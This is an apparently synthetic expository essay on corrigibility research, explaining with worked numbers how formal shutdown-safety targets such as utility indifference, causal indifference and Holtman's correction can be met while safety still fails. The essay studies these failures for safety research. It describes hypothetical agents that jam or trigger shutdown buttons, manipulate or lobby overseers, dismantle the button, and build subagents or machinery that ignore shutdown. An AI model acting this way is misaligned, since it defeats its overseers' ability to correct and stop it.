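# When a formal AI safety target is met and the intended safety property still fails

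## How a formal safety target can be met while the danger remains

In AI safety research, a *formal target* is a precise condition that researchers build a system to meet, or prove that it meets. It stands in for an *intended property*, the safety aim itself, which people usually state in words. For example, one intended property is that a machine lets its operators switch it off. To capture this, researchers have proposed the formal target that the machine's expected score is the same whether or not anyone presses the off button. A machine can meet this target and still build helpers that no button stops. Researchers have found similar gaps in proposals for limiting a machine's side effects and for making it defer to people, and in tests of what a language model believes.

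An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It is *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. A *subagent* is a separate system that an agent builds or programs and that may act without that agent's control. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the idea of corrigibility in *Corrigibility* (2015), where they hold that a corrigible agent creates new agents only if those are corrigible too.

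### Why researchers want a formal target

A person's intention may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, or an outcome that the person would have endorsed if asked, so after an accident it is easy to find some version of the intention that the machine violated. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes this objection to the whole concept of alignment. If every bad outcome counts as evidence of misalignment, then misalignment explains every failure and nobody can test for it, so the target has to be defined in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that the literature defines alignment in several ways, some of them incompatible, and that much current work settles for "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", which leaves "intended" ambiguous.

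Safety claims also differ in kind from claims about performance. A developer can show that a model translates Finnish by giving examples, but no collection of examples can show that it will never help anyone poison a reservoir. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to demonstrate what nobody can make it do, so the 0.1% of test cases that failed matter more than the 99.9% that passed. Testing alone is weak support for such a claim. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that users got round ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, even though it had gone through several months of detailed evaluation. A proof, by contrast, covers every case that its assumptions allow, including cases that no tester thought of.

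A more modest use of formal definitions is to compare proposals. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) put several algorithms for safe shutdown into one framework and found that the earlier ones met the paper's standard only under strong assumptions. Soares and colleagues meant their shutdown button to be a small model for studying incentives and did not expect anyone to attach it to a real machine.

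### What a proof gives, and three ways it can disappoint

A proof of safety is conditional on a model of the world and a definition of what is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Any of the three can fail on its own. Even a modest aim such as "never cause harm to a person" is difficult to formalise, because harm and causation are both hard to define.

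Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, made a similar point about the software in nuclear warning systems. A proof of correctness shows that two descriptions, the program and its specification, agree, and Smith wanted to rename it a proof of "relative consistency". Suppose a programmer wants to split a number into two smaller factors and writes the specification "given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C". Someone proves that the program meets it. The programmer types in 14, expecting 2 and 7, but gets 1 and 14, because the program always returns 1 and C. The proof is valid, since 1 × 14 = 14, but the specification omits the requirement that the factors be other than 1 and C. Even if the programmer adds a rule excluding 1, a new version of the program can meet the specification by returning −1 and −14.

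An answer of 3 and 5 would have been an *unmet target*, meaning that the system does not satisfy the condition, perhaps because the proof contains an error or training produced something other than what the designers specified. The answer 1 and 14 is a *missed aim*. Every assumption in the model holds and the system satisfies the target, but the intended property fails even within the model. In a third case, the *false model*, the system satisfies the target on paper, but the model is wrong about the world in some way that matters. Smith's example is the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, which reported a large Soviet missile attack on October 5, 1960. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not allowed for. Nobody had proved that system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would have made no difference, because it would have relied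 on a model that left out the moon.

Ordinary software offers some evidence of how these failures occur in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that coordinate data across several servers, all with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs. The team searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, whereas mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs, so the proofs worked for the part they covered. Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Chapar, for example, assumed a network that never loses or repeats messages but ran on one that does both, so a user could see the reply to a message without seeing the message. Two other bugs were in specifications or tests of them. IronFleet's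 specification left out an intended requirement, that a server carry out each request exactly once, so a server could repeat a request and still conform. The team acknowledges that three research prototypes are a small sample.

Most of the AI cases discussed below are missed aims. A more accurate model of the world would not fix them, because the problem is already present in the idealised version. Some cases involve false models, mainly where a proof assumes something about how people behave, and the two categories are not always easy to separate. Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference, a method that compensates an agent for being shut down, produces acceptable shutdown behaviour under several conditions. One condition, which they call a bridging assumption, is that an agent with no stake in the shutdown order will leave the human alert enough to give it when needed. This assumption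 contains the hard part of the problem, and if it is wrong, one could say either that the model was false or that the target was incomplete.

Every specification omits something, so a difference between target and aim is not necessarily a defect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a more useful test, which is whether optimising the stated criterion can select behaviour that violates the requirements people had in mind. A good counterexample shows such behaviour. The same paper warns against blaming the objective by default. An observed failure may come from the specification, the learning process, the execution, or some mixture of them, and investigators have to establish which.

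### Utilities, penalties and incentives

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome. Most of the cases concern agents that choose the action with the highest *expected utility*, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Soares and colleagues use a coin toss in which heads has a utility of 10 and tails has a utility of 0. With a fair coin, the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent would choose the toss over a guaranteed utility of 4 but not over a guaranteed 6.

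Their model of shutdown has three steps. The agent takes an action a₁, makes an observation o (for instance, whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button), and then takes a final action a₂. One solves the problem backwards. For each combination of a₁ and o, find the a₂ with the highest utility. Then score each possible first action by

Σₒ p(o; a₁) × U(a₁, o, best a₂),

where p(o; a₁) is the probability of observing o after doing a₁, and the sum runs over all the possible observations. The term to watch is p(o; a₁), because it lets the first action change what the agent goes on to observe. Say that finished work is worth 10, that shutdown is worth 0, and that the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. Leaving the button alone is worth 5. Jamming the button costs 1 and guarantees the rest, so it is worth 9, and the agent jams it. Nobody wrote resistance to shutdown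 into the utility function. It falls out of the arithmetic.

A designer can try to discourage bad behaviour by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward. The total is then R − λD, where R is the reward for the task, D measures something the designer wants less of, and λ sets how much D counts. In an *impact penalty*, D is the change in the world relative to a *baseline*, the state with which the designer compares the actual one. Suppose a robot can do a job quickly, for a reward of 10, and break three things, or do it carefully, for a reward of 8, and break nothing. With λ = 2, the quick way scores 10 − 2 × 3 = 4 and the careful way scores 8, so the penalty favours the careful way. But if a third way earns 10 and causes only damage that D does not count, it scores 10, higher than either of the others.

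Soares and colleagues object to penalizing deception and would rather remove the incentive for it. An agent that gains from its programmers' false beliefs still gains from them after a penalty is added, so it has reason to look for ways of producing false beliefs that fall outside the written definition of "deception". They add that the search is a bad sign even if it fails, because it means the programmers have built a machine that looks for ways to harm them.

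*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines what counts as removing an incentive. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given observations, and it is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility. Roughly, a design gives the agent an incentive to behave in some way if *every* optimal policy behaves that way; it is not enough that some optimal policy might. The paper's main safety example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Because posts influence the user's opinions and opinions influence clicks, the system can increase its reward by changing the user's opinions. The proposed redesign instead rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This removes the incentive, because changing the user's opinions no longer increases the reward.

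But the posts still influence the user. The definition deliberately excludes side effects, and Everitt and colleagues note that all optimal policies might push a variable in the same direction even when there is no incentive to control it. Whether this is a problem depends on the informal aim. If the aim was to stop the system from using people's opinions as a means to its objective, the redesign may well achieve it. But if it was to prevent people's politics from drifting because of what the system shows them, a recommender could fully meet the formal target while the drift continued.

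### Goodhart's law and the two places where optimisation enters

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure which tracks an aim tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original version, in which any observed statistical pattern will "tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. For example, in 2009 New Zealand's government set hospitals a target of admitting, discharging or transferring 95% of emergency patients within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) followed four hospitals and found that gaming intensified only after the target had brought real improvements, most of them in its first eighteen months. Some staff misreported, recording patients as gone while they were still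 in the department. Others moved patients to short-stay units as the deadline approached, which formally met the target. At one hospital, the share of patients dealt with within six hours rose from 55.5% before the target to 97.8% in late 2012. That year, 24% of its emergency patients had a recorded stay of under fifteen minutes, largely because the hospital was counting family doctors' referrals that it sent straight to a short-stay unit.

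Formal safety targets involve optimisation twice. The agent searches for actions that score well, and if one of those actions does harm, a capable search will tend to find it. Before that, researchers search among possible definitions and keep the ones they can prove things about. Smith saw a version of this in software, where people who set out to show that a program meets its specification almost always end up adjusting both until they agree. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that they define safe shutdown by what the agent does, rather than what it intends, partly because behaviour is easier to test. They also point out that an agent could meet their definition by curing cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Accepting this seems defensible in a first definition. Still, the fact that a definition yields theorems is no evidence that it captures the aim, and if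 researchers are rewarded for theorems, they will probably accumulate definitions that yield them. The strength of this effect is harder to estimate than that of the agent's search, because nobody can write it down as an expected utility and solve for the answer.

For each proposal, we ask what the target was, why the proposal meets it, what the counterexample is, what the target left out, and whether the repair worked.

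## Utility indifference and the incentive to press the shutdown button

Utility indifference, which compensates an agent for being shut down, began as a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for controlling a machine whose motives nobody fully understands. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it has turned against humanity. The detonator alone does not stop the AI from misbehaving, because the AI can first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But an AI that rated an explosion exactly as highly as a successful rebellion would have no reason to do this. It would probably rebel with the detonator still in human hands, since a plan that ignores the explosives is simpler and so less likely to fail.

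A designer could simply assign the explosion the same utility as rebellion. That requires knowing the utility of rebellion, though, and a designer who knew it would set it to zero and be done. Armstrong's method gets round this. Let X be a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that almost certainly sets off the explosives if it comes out as 1. Group together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the moment of X. Within each group, let U(E₁) be the average utility of the worlds where X = 1, and U(E₀) the average where X = 0. Leave the X = 0 worlds as they are, and change the utility u of each X = 1 world to

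u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

If the AI's expected utility is 10 when X = 0 and 0 when X = 1, the adjustment adds 10 to the utility of every world where X = 1, so the two averages match. The adjustment uses only averages of the utility function u, so nobody has to understand what u rewards.

The method requires that the probability of X stay the same whatever the AI does, which is one reason Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) later called such events *unriggable*, meaning that no policy open to the agent changes their probability.

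*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) replaced the explosives with a button that sends a shutdown signal along a wire. A random event on the wire almost always lets the signal through but has a tiny chance of blocking it, and the compensation makes the AI value the two results equally. This changes the AI's values but leaves its beliefs accurate. Armstrong preferred it to making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button, because such a belief is hard to define in basic terms and planting a falsehood in a very capable machine could have unpredictable effects.

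### Why a fixed payoff fails

Armstrong also co-wrote *Corrigibility* with Soares and two others. The paper moved the idea into a three-step model of first action a₁, observation and second action a₂. The agent's utility function combines two others, U_N and U_S. U_N is the programmers' first attempt to write down their goals, and they do not trust it. U_S rewards shutting down. The paper takes U_S as given, an assumption it calls unrealistic. For example, if a machine is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all its heavy equipment at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building first would keep parts of the machine running for hours or days.

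The combined function U should meet five desiderata:

1. It gives the agent reason to shut down after a press.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It gives the agent reason to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

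The simplest combination uses U_N if the button is not pressed and assigns a fixed utility c to shutting down if it is. In the earlier example, finished work is worth 10, the chance of a press is 0.5, and the agent can jam the button, which lowers its utility by 1. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c, while jamming it is still worth 9, so the agent jams the button whenever c is below 8. Suppose the agent can also alarm the programmers, which raises the chance of a press to 0.9 and lowers the agent's utility by 1 if they do not press. Alarming them is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c, which is better than leaving the button alone when c exceeds 10.25.

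Soares and colleagues prove that both failures are general. If an agent can make a button press less likely at some loss of utility, it will do so when the payoff for shutdown is low enough, and it will likewise accept a loss to make a press more likely when that payoff is high enough. The second failure may be more alarming, because an agent that has an incentive to be shut down but cannot reach the button might deliberately cause harm until the programmers press it.

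Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, shows the same dilemma on a small grid. An agent has to reach a target tile and crosses a tile on the way that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. By default, the agent walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designer penalises refusal, the agent first detours to the button to disable requests. If the designer rewards acceptance, the agent doubles back over the tile to trigger a request that would not otherwise have come. On a grid this small, the designer could penalise the detour as well, but Hudson points out that this stops working once there are more ways to block a request than anyone can list.

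In the numerical example, any c between 8 and 10.25 produces good behaviour. The less value the agent loses through manipulation, the closer c has to be to 10, the value of carrying on. Setting c to 10 works only until the agent's prospects change. If the agent finds a better method and carrying on is now worth 20, jamming the button is worth 19 and leaving it alone is worth only 15. If the project goes badly and carrying on is worth only 4, alarming the programmers is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.3, and leaving the button alone is worth only 7.

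The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved a related result under six assumptions about how an agent forms preferences and plans ahead. An agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the button is not pressed will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, does not dispute the proof but doubts that it shows much about catastrophic risk. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it tampered with the button. An agent with some respect for human wishes would violate that assumption as soon as somebody asked it to shut down, and it would also treat an urgent request as a sign that carrying on might end badly. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to.

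This seems a fair objection to the claim that capable agents in general will resist shutdown in a catastrophe, but it has less force against the design problem. Soares and colleagues want a button that works when U_N is wrong, and a designer who does not trust U_N can hardly rely on it to give the right weight to obeying orders.

### A payment that follows the agent's prospects

Since no fixed number will do, utility indifference makes the payment depend on what the agent has done. U equals U_N if there is no press and U_S + f(a₁) if there is one, where

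f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

Here E[U_N | no press; a₁] is the average of U_N over the cases without a press, given that the agent's first action was a₁. Adding this term makes up for the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on. The subtracted term removes the utility it expects under U_S, so that the agent doesn't gain from shutdown either.

The definition avoids circularity even though f depends on what the agent does after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. This is because f(a₁) is already fixed when the agent chooses a₂. Adding the same constant to every remaining option leaves their ranking unchanged, so after a press the agent picks whichever a₂ is best under U_S. It therefore shuts down, which satisfies the first desideratum.

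To find out how the agent chooses its first action, let p be the chance of a press after a₁. The expected utility of a₁ is

E[U; a₁] = (1 − p) × E[U_N | no press; a₁] + p × (E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁)).

Now substitute the definition of f into the last bracket. The two U_S terms cancel, and the bracket reduces to E[U_N | no press; a₁]. This gives

E[U; a₁] = (1 − p) × E[U_N | no press; a₁] + p × E[U_N | no press; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

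The probability of a press no longer affects the agent's expected utility. In the running example, carrying on is worth 10 and shutdown 0, so the compensation f is 10, and leaving the button alone is worth 10 whether or not anyone presses it. Jamming the button and alarming the programmers are each worth 9. If the value of carrying on rises to 20, so does the compensation.

Soares and colleagues proved that, of two first actions, the agent takes the one with the higher value of E[U_N | no press; a₁], regardless of how each affects p. It will therefore not give up any of this value merely to change the chance of a press. This guarantee is similar to the second and third desiderata but weaker than either, because the value is an average over the worlds without a press, and an action can raise that average by changing *which* worlds have no press.

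By another theorem in the paper, the agent chooses its first action exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes nobody will press the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a general result of this kind for unriggable events. Suppose an agent receives the same fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads, and it cannot affect the coin. Its choices matter only if the coin lands tails, so it will bet on tails at any odds, just like an agent convinced that heads is impossible. However, an agent can usually cause the shutdown button to be pressed.

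### The coin and the arm

The counterexample in *Corrigibility* is a coin toss in which U_N assigns 10 to heads and 0 to tails. The agent first chooses either to watch the coin or to build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. It then observes how the coin landed and whether the button was pressed.

If the agent watches, the coin and the button have nothing to do with each other. Half of the worlds without a press are heads worlds, and the action is worth

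0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If it builds the arm, tails always brings a press. Every world without a press is therefore a heads world, and the action is worth

1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

So the agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and outcomes are no better under U_N. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, the agent shuts down, and the compensation raises its utility to the average for worlds without a press. That average is now 10, because the arm has moved all the bad outcomes into the worlds with a press.

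The agent has caused its own shutdown, which violates the third desideratum even though the theorem holds. It prefers the arm because the arm links the press to tails, not because of how likely a press is. It would use the arm even if doing so reduced its utility by 4, since it would still get 6 rather than 5.

The agent will also accept bets with very long odds. Suppose a lottery ticket and an arm that can press the shutdown button together cost 1, and the ticket has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning 1,000,000. On an ordinary expected-value calculation, the package is worth 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. But if the arm presses the button whenever the ticket loses, the button stays unpressed only when the ticket wins, so the agent values the package at 999,999. Soares and colleagues warn of an agent that takes wild gambles and triggers its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

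The agent can also have an incentive to prevent presses. Suppose somebody else has already built an arm that presses the button on heads. The worlds without a press are then all tails worlds, worth 0, and the agent can get back to 5 by removing the arm. This prevents presses that would follow good news, which violates the second desideratum. The incentive is more worrying if a group of programmers takes the place of the arm. If they tend to press the button whenever something happens that U_N rates very highly, the agent has an incentive to change the programmers. This is close to the situation the button is for, since U_N may be mistaken and the humans may be alarmed by exactly the events it rates highest.

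An agent that cannot reach the button can get people to press it. It commits in advance to doing something destructive whenever its results are bad, and the programmers respond by shutting it down. The calculation is the same as for the coin, because the bad outcomes all end in a press and the agent expects compensation equal to the utility of the good ones.

This failure to meet the intended aim was easy to overlook. Nate Soares, posting as So8res, announced the paper in *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (2014) and admitted in the comments that the team had taken a while to notice the problem in its first version.

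Armstrong's own version, set out in the short note *indifference utility functions*, handles the coin better. The agent switches from U_N to U_S only if the button is pressed *and* the signal gets through, and the compensation is based on what the agent would expect under U_N if the button were pressed and the signal failed. If the agent builds the arm and the coin lands tails, the compensation is now based on a world with tails, a press and a failed signal, which is worth 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, no more than watching.

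This depends on the agent being unable to tamper with the wire. If it could, it might arrange for a press in every case and let the signal fail only on heads, which would bring the compensation back to 10. The failure would then come from a false model, because the proof assumed an event that the agent could not influence.

Soares and colleagues note that even with a tamper-proof wire, Armstrong's agent acts as if its beliefs were wrong and will accept bad gambles. Suppose the button is certain to be pressed, and the wire fails one time in a million. The agent is offered a bet that gains it 1 if the signal fails and loses it 1,000 if the signal gets through. It takes the bet, despite an average loss of almost 1,000, because the compensation covers any loss when the signal arrives.

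### Machinery that ignores the button

The second failure concerns the fourth desideratum and does not depend on manipulating probabilities. An agent is about to start a construction project and will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It can make the machines stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button, which takes slightly more time and computing power, or it can leave that feature out.

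Let ε be what the agent gains under U_N, in the worlds without a press, by leaving the feature out. Let δ be what it loses under U_S, in the worlds with a press, because the machines carry on. Theorem 6 of *Corrigibility* states that the agent leaves the feature out whenever ε is above zero, however small ε is and however large δ is. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 1,000,000, the sums could look like this:

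| First action | U_N, no press | U_S, after a press | Compensation f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that halt | 99.99 | 0 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| Machines that ignore the button | 100 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 100 |

U_S correctly scores the runaway machines as a disaster. But f subtracts the expected value of U_S, and subtracting −1,000,000 adds 1,000,000. This fully compensates the agent for the disaster, and the agent also gets the extra 0.01, so it ends up with a higher score even if somebody presses the button. The derivation also shows this, because U_S cancels before the agent compares any actions, so nothing that happens under U_S can influence a₁.

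The agent still meets the formal target to the letter, and after a press it shuts itself down. Its machines keep digging.

This can happen even if the agent builds nothing. In the comments on the announcement, V_V described programmers who press the button with a remote-controlled robotic arm, and an agent that takes the arm apart to make paperclips. The agent does this because it can use the parts, not to avoid shutdown. So8res replied that this was the problem in Theorem 6. V_V then observed that the case ε = 0 is not safe either, since an agent that gains nothing by destroying the arm also has no reason to spare it.

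Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Utility indifference* credits the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who both helped write *Corrigibility*, and draws from it the rule of thumb "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." The article extends the problem to agents that make a series of decisions and recalculate the compensation as they go. If such an agent does not allow for the recalculation when it plans, it will disapprove of what its future self does. If it does, any harm to the prospects of a good shutdown brings a matching rise in compensation, so the agent behaves as if U_S did not exist. Such an agent, if it can rewrite its own code, will not keep the part that shuts it down.

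Armstrong anticipated some of these problems. The 2010 report warns that a self-improving AI might undermine indifference, for example by raising the utility of rebellion in worlds that the adjustment does not cover, and calls for great care. The 2015 paper concedes that an indifferent AI may dismantle the button if it needs raw materials, and concludes that designers must combine indifference with more active measures. It also describes the agent's willingness to sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny amount of value now as "a feature of the setup, not a bug", though perhaps an undesirable one.

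Armstrong's version with the wire deals with the coin but leaves the machinery as it was, so it does not seem to escape the second failure. Directly after discussing Theorem 6, *Corrigibility* says that this version averts "this particular failure mode". That looks like a slip, at least for the formula in *indifference utility functions*, which subtracts the expected value of the new utility function just as f does. A lemma in Armstrong's 2015 paper also suggests that the failure remains. By that lemma, an agent is indifferent between actions that change how well its future utility function will do if they bring no gain or loss to its present one.

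### Why the second failure looked harder to fix

Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable because they could identify the mistake. The compensation uses a conditional average, taken over only the worlds where the button happens not to be pressed. They compare this to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by what they are evidence for and which the philosopher David Lewis criticised for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". The arm ensures that "no press" would be evidence of heads without making heads any more likely.

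A counterfactual average is instead based on how the coin would have landed if something had held the button up, whatever the arm was doing. The coin would still have landed heads half the time, so the arm is worth 5, the same as watching, and an agent would not build it if building it used any resources. Soares and colleagues left the details to future work, and readers of the announcement soon proposed counterfactual versions in the comments. Armstrong showed that one of these was open to a kind of blackmail.

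Using a counterfactual average does not by itself fix the heavy machinery case. As long as the compensation subtracts the expected value of U_S, however that value is calculated, it makes up for whatever the agent loses by making shutdown go badly. Soares and colleagues call this fairly central to the balancing technique, which seems right, because without the subtraction the agent would again have a stake in whether the button is pressed, which was the original problem.

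The desiderata also conflict with each other. The fifth requires the agent to maximise U_N until somebody presses the button, while the fourth requires it to care whether its machines will stop. If building machines that halt yields 0.01 less U_N than building ones that don't, an agent that maximises U_N will not build them. The word "otherwise" in the fifth desideratum obscures the question of how much U_N an agent should give up to keep itself and its creations stoppable. An agent that gives up nothing builds the runaway machines. An agent that gives up whatever it takes could use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it would shut down if told to. The right amount lies somewhere in between, but the five desiderata do not specify it.

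A commenter on the Arbital article criticizes the approach more broadly, arguing that people became interested in corrigibility because they expected it to follow from some kind of intellectual humility, and that utility indifference treats the symptoms without providing that humility. The criticism fits the machinery case. A machine that suspected its own goals were wrong would have a reason to keep the cranes stoppable, whereas the compensated agent is as committed to U_N as ever. But somebody would also have to turn "suspects that its goals are wrong" into a formal target, and Soares and colleagues wrote that they were nowhere near being able to do so.

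## Later definitions that tried to repair the shutdown button

Both failures of utility indifference came from compensation that depended on the agent's first action. One alternative is to fix the weights on the press and no-press cases in advance, so that the agent's actions can't change them.

### Causal indifference

Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, does this with a hidden three-sided die. One side comes up with a tiny probability ε, and an invisible mechanism then holds the shutdown button up however hard anyone pushes. Another side also has probability ε, and a mechanism then pushes the button down. The rest of the time the button works normally. The agent sees the button but not the die, and its utility function counts only the two rare cases. Leaving out the common factor ε, the agent maximises

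q × E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(press)],

where q is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The word "do" marks an intervention. Something from outside sets the button, so its position is no evidence about anything that would normally have led to a press. Carey and Everitt call this method causal indifference.

In the coin example, heads is worth 10, tails and shutdown are each worth 0, and q = 0.5. An agent that just watches the coin scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. If it builds the arm, the arm pushes at the button after tails, but in the "no press" case the mechanism holds the button up anyway. The coin still lands heads half the time, so the score is still 2.5. If the arm costs 1 to build, the score falls to 2, so the agent does not build it.

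The agent also chooses the right construction machinery. Machines that halt score 0.5 × 99.99 + 0.5 × 0 = 49.995, and machines that ignore the button score 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = −499,950. The agent cannot change the weights, so no compensation is needed and U_S stays in the sum. The constant q also sets how much U_N the agent should give up to keep its creations stoppable, which the five desiderata left open. At q = 0.5, it trades one unit of U_N for one unit of U_S. As q approaches 1, it gives less and less weight to shutdown, and Taylor notes that a value very close to 1 recovers a variant of utility indifference.

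Taylor nevertheless thinks the method fails, for two reasons. One is that the agent makes bad bets, because in the cases it counts, the button's position is unrelated to what the human wanted. Suppose the human tries to press the button half the time, and somebody offers the agent a bet that pays 3 if the button's position does not match the human's attempt and costs 1 if it does. The agent values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 and accepts. In reality the button nearly always works, so the agent nearly always loses.

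The other problem, which Yudkowsky pointed out, is more dangerous. Suppose people push the button, it sticks, and they use bombs instead. This is very rare, but the U_N term covers only cases in which the button sticks, and bombs are bad for U_N. The agent therefore has an incentive to prevent people from using them, perhaps through psychological manipulation. People could be told not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor considered this brittle and unrealistic. Both problems arise because the agent ignores nearly everything that is likely to happen, and Taylor was unsure whether any version of indifference could avoid that.

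A causally indifferent agent also has no reason to keep people informed. Carey and Everitt show this with a human who wants the agent to shut down half the time and, if left alone, asks for it in exactly those cases. The agent can earn a little extra reward by manipulating this person, who may then fail to ask, and it does so. It would obey any request, but some requests never come, and the human's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down. The intervention removes the agent's influence on the human's decision from the agent's calculation, but that influence still exists in the world. Since the agent loses nothing when its overseer is misinformed, any small side benefit is enough to make it manipulate.

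### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) returned to compensation but calculated it differently, and tested it in a simulated car factory. An agent runs the factory for 25 time steps and can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric cars in each step. At first it follows a reward function R_N, which gives 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. When people press a button to stop petrol production, the agent switches to R_S, which gives −2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. Without lobbying, people press the button after the sixth step. The agent can instead build 9 petrol cars in a step and use the spare capacity to lobby people to press the button later or earlier.

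A step of petrol production earns 20, and a step of electric production earns 10. If one step of lobbying delays the button press by one step, the agent gives up 2 to gain 10, so it lobbies. In the simulations, an agent with enough lobbying power delayed the press for the factory's whole lifetime. Changing the payoff by hand works only at one exact value. When electric cars earned 2 each after the press, the agent stopped lobbying, but at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

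Holtman instead has the agent calculate a correction at the moment of the press:

f = V_N − V_S.

V_N is the total reward the agent could still earn if R_N stayed in force, and V_S is the total it could earn under R_S. With 19 steps left, and ignoring the discount that Holtman applies to later rewards, V_N is 19 × 20 = 380 and V_S is 19 × 10 = 190. The correction is the difference, 190. Adding it to the 190 from electric cars gives the agent the same 380 it would have earned from petrol cars. Each step of lobbying now reduces the agent's reward by 2 and brings no gain in return. At every level of lobbying power that Holtman tried with this correction, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars for the rest.

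This version also deals with the coin, because the agent works out V_N from the actual state of the world when the button is pressed. If the coin has landed tails, V_N is 0, and an arm that presses the button cannot change that.

Because the minus sign in front of V_S remains, the agent is still careless about what happens after a press. In one simulation, a fault was going to destroy the electric production line at step 10, and the agent could prevent it by building one car fewer at step 3. It didn't do so, and after the press it built electric cars for three steps and then nothing. In another, it halted production in the sixth step to install better petrol equipment, which it never used because the press came immediately afterwards. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, calls this "bureaucratic blindness", comparing the agent to officials who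 keep approving solar-panel subsidies until the policy changes, although they know that the subsidies do not work.

Holtman's remedy adds a penalty to R_N, so that the agent loses 10,000 in any step where V_S is below 5. The penalty applies equally in the imagined future that the agent uses to calculate V_N, so its size does not depend on when the button is pressed and it gives the agent no reason to lobby. With the penalty, the agent gave up the one car and saved the electric line.

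The penalty also affects which subagents the agent builds. The agent could add a second petrol line, run by a subagent that either obeyed a stop signal or ignored it, and both kinds cost the same. The agent was indifferent between them with the correction alone, but chose the one that obeyed when the penalty was added. After a press, a line that ignored the signal would keep producing 10 petrol cars a step, worth −20, while the main line earned only 10, so V_S would be negative and the penalty would apply.

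But the penalty depends on how well the agent could do under R_S overall, which is not the same as whether its creations stop. If the main line could make 30 electric cars a step, an unstoppable petrol line would still leave 30 − 20 = 10 a step, enough to avoid the penalty. The agent would then build the unstoppable line if it were even slightly cheaper.

Holtman also tried leaving out the penalty and giving the agent only nine-tenths of the correction. After a press, the agent expects V_S + 0.9 × (V_N − V_S), which equals 0.9 × V_N + 0.1 × V_S. The small weight on V_S was enough to make it build the stoppable line. But the agent loses a tenth of the difference between V_N and V_S whenever people press the button, and it spent two steps lobbying for a later press. The weight resembles 1 − q in causal indifference, except that here the agent can still influence when the press comes, so giving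 any weight to what follows a press also gives the agent some incentive to change the timing.

Neither version catches a subagent that builds only petrol engines. R_S counts finished cars, so it doesn't penalise the agent for an unstoppable engine plant. Penalising unstoppable subagents directly would require definitions of "subagent" and "stopped" with few loopholes. Even then, it is unclear what the agent should do about, for example, a hobby club it founded and subsidises, whose members build engines for fun. It could end the subsidy, but Holtman doubts that it would have the right to disband the club.

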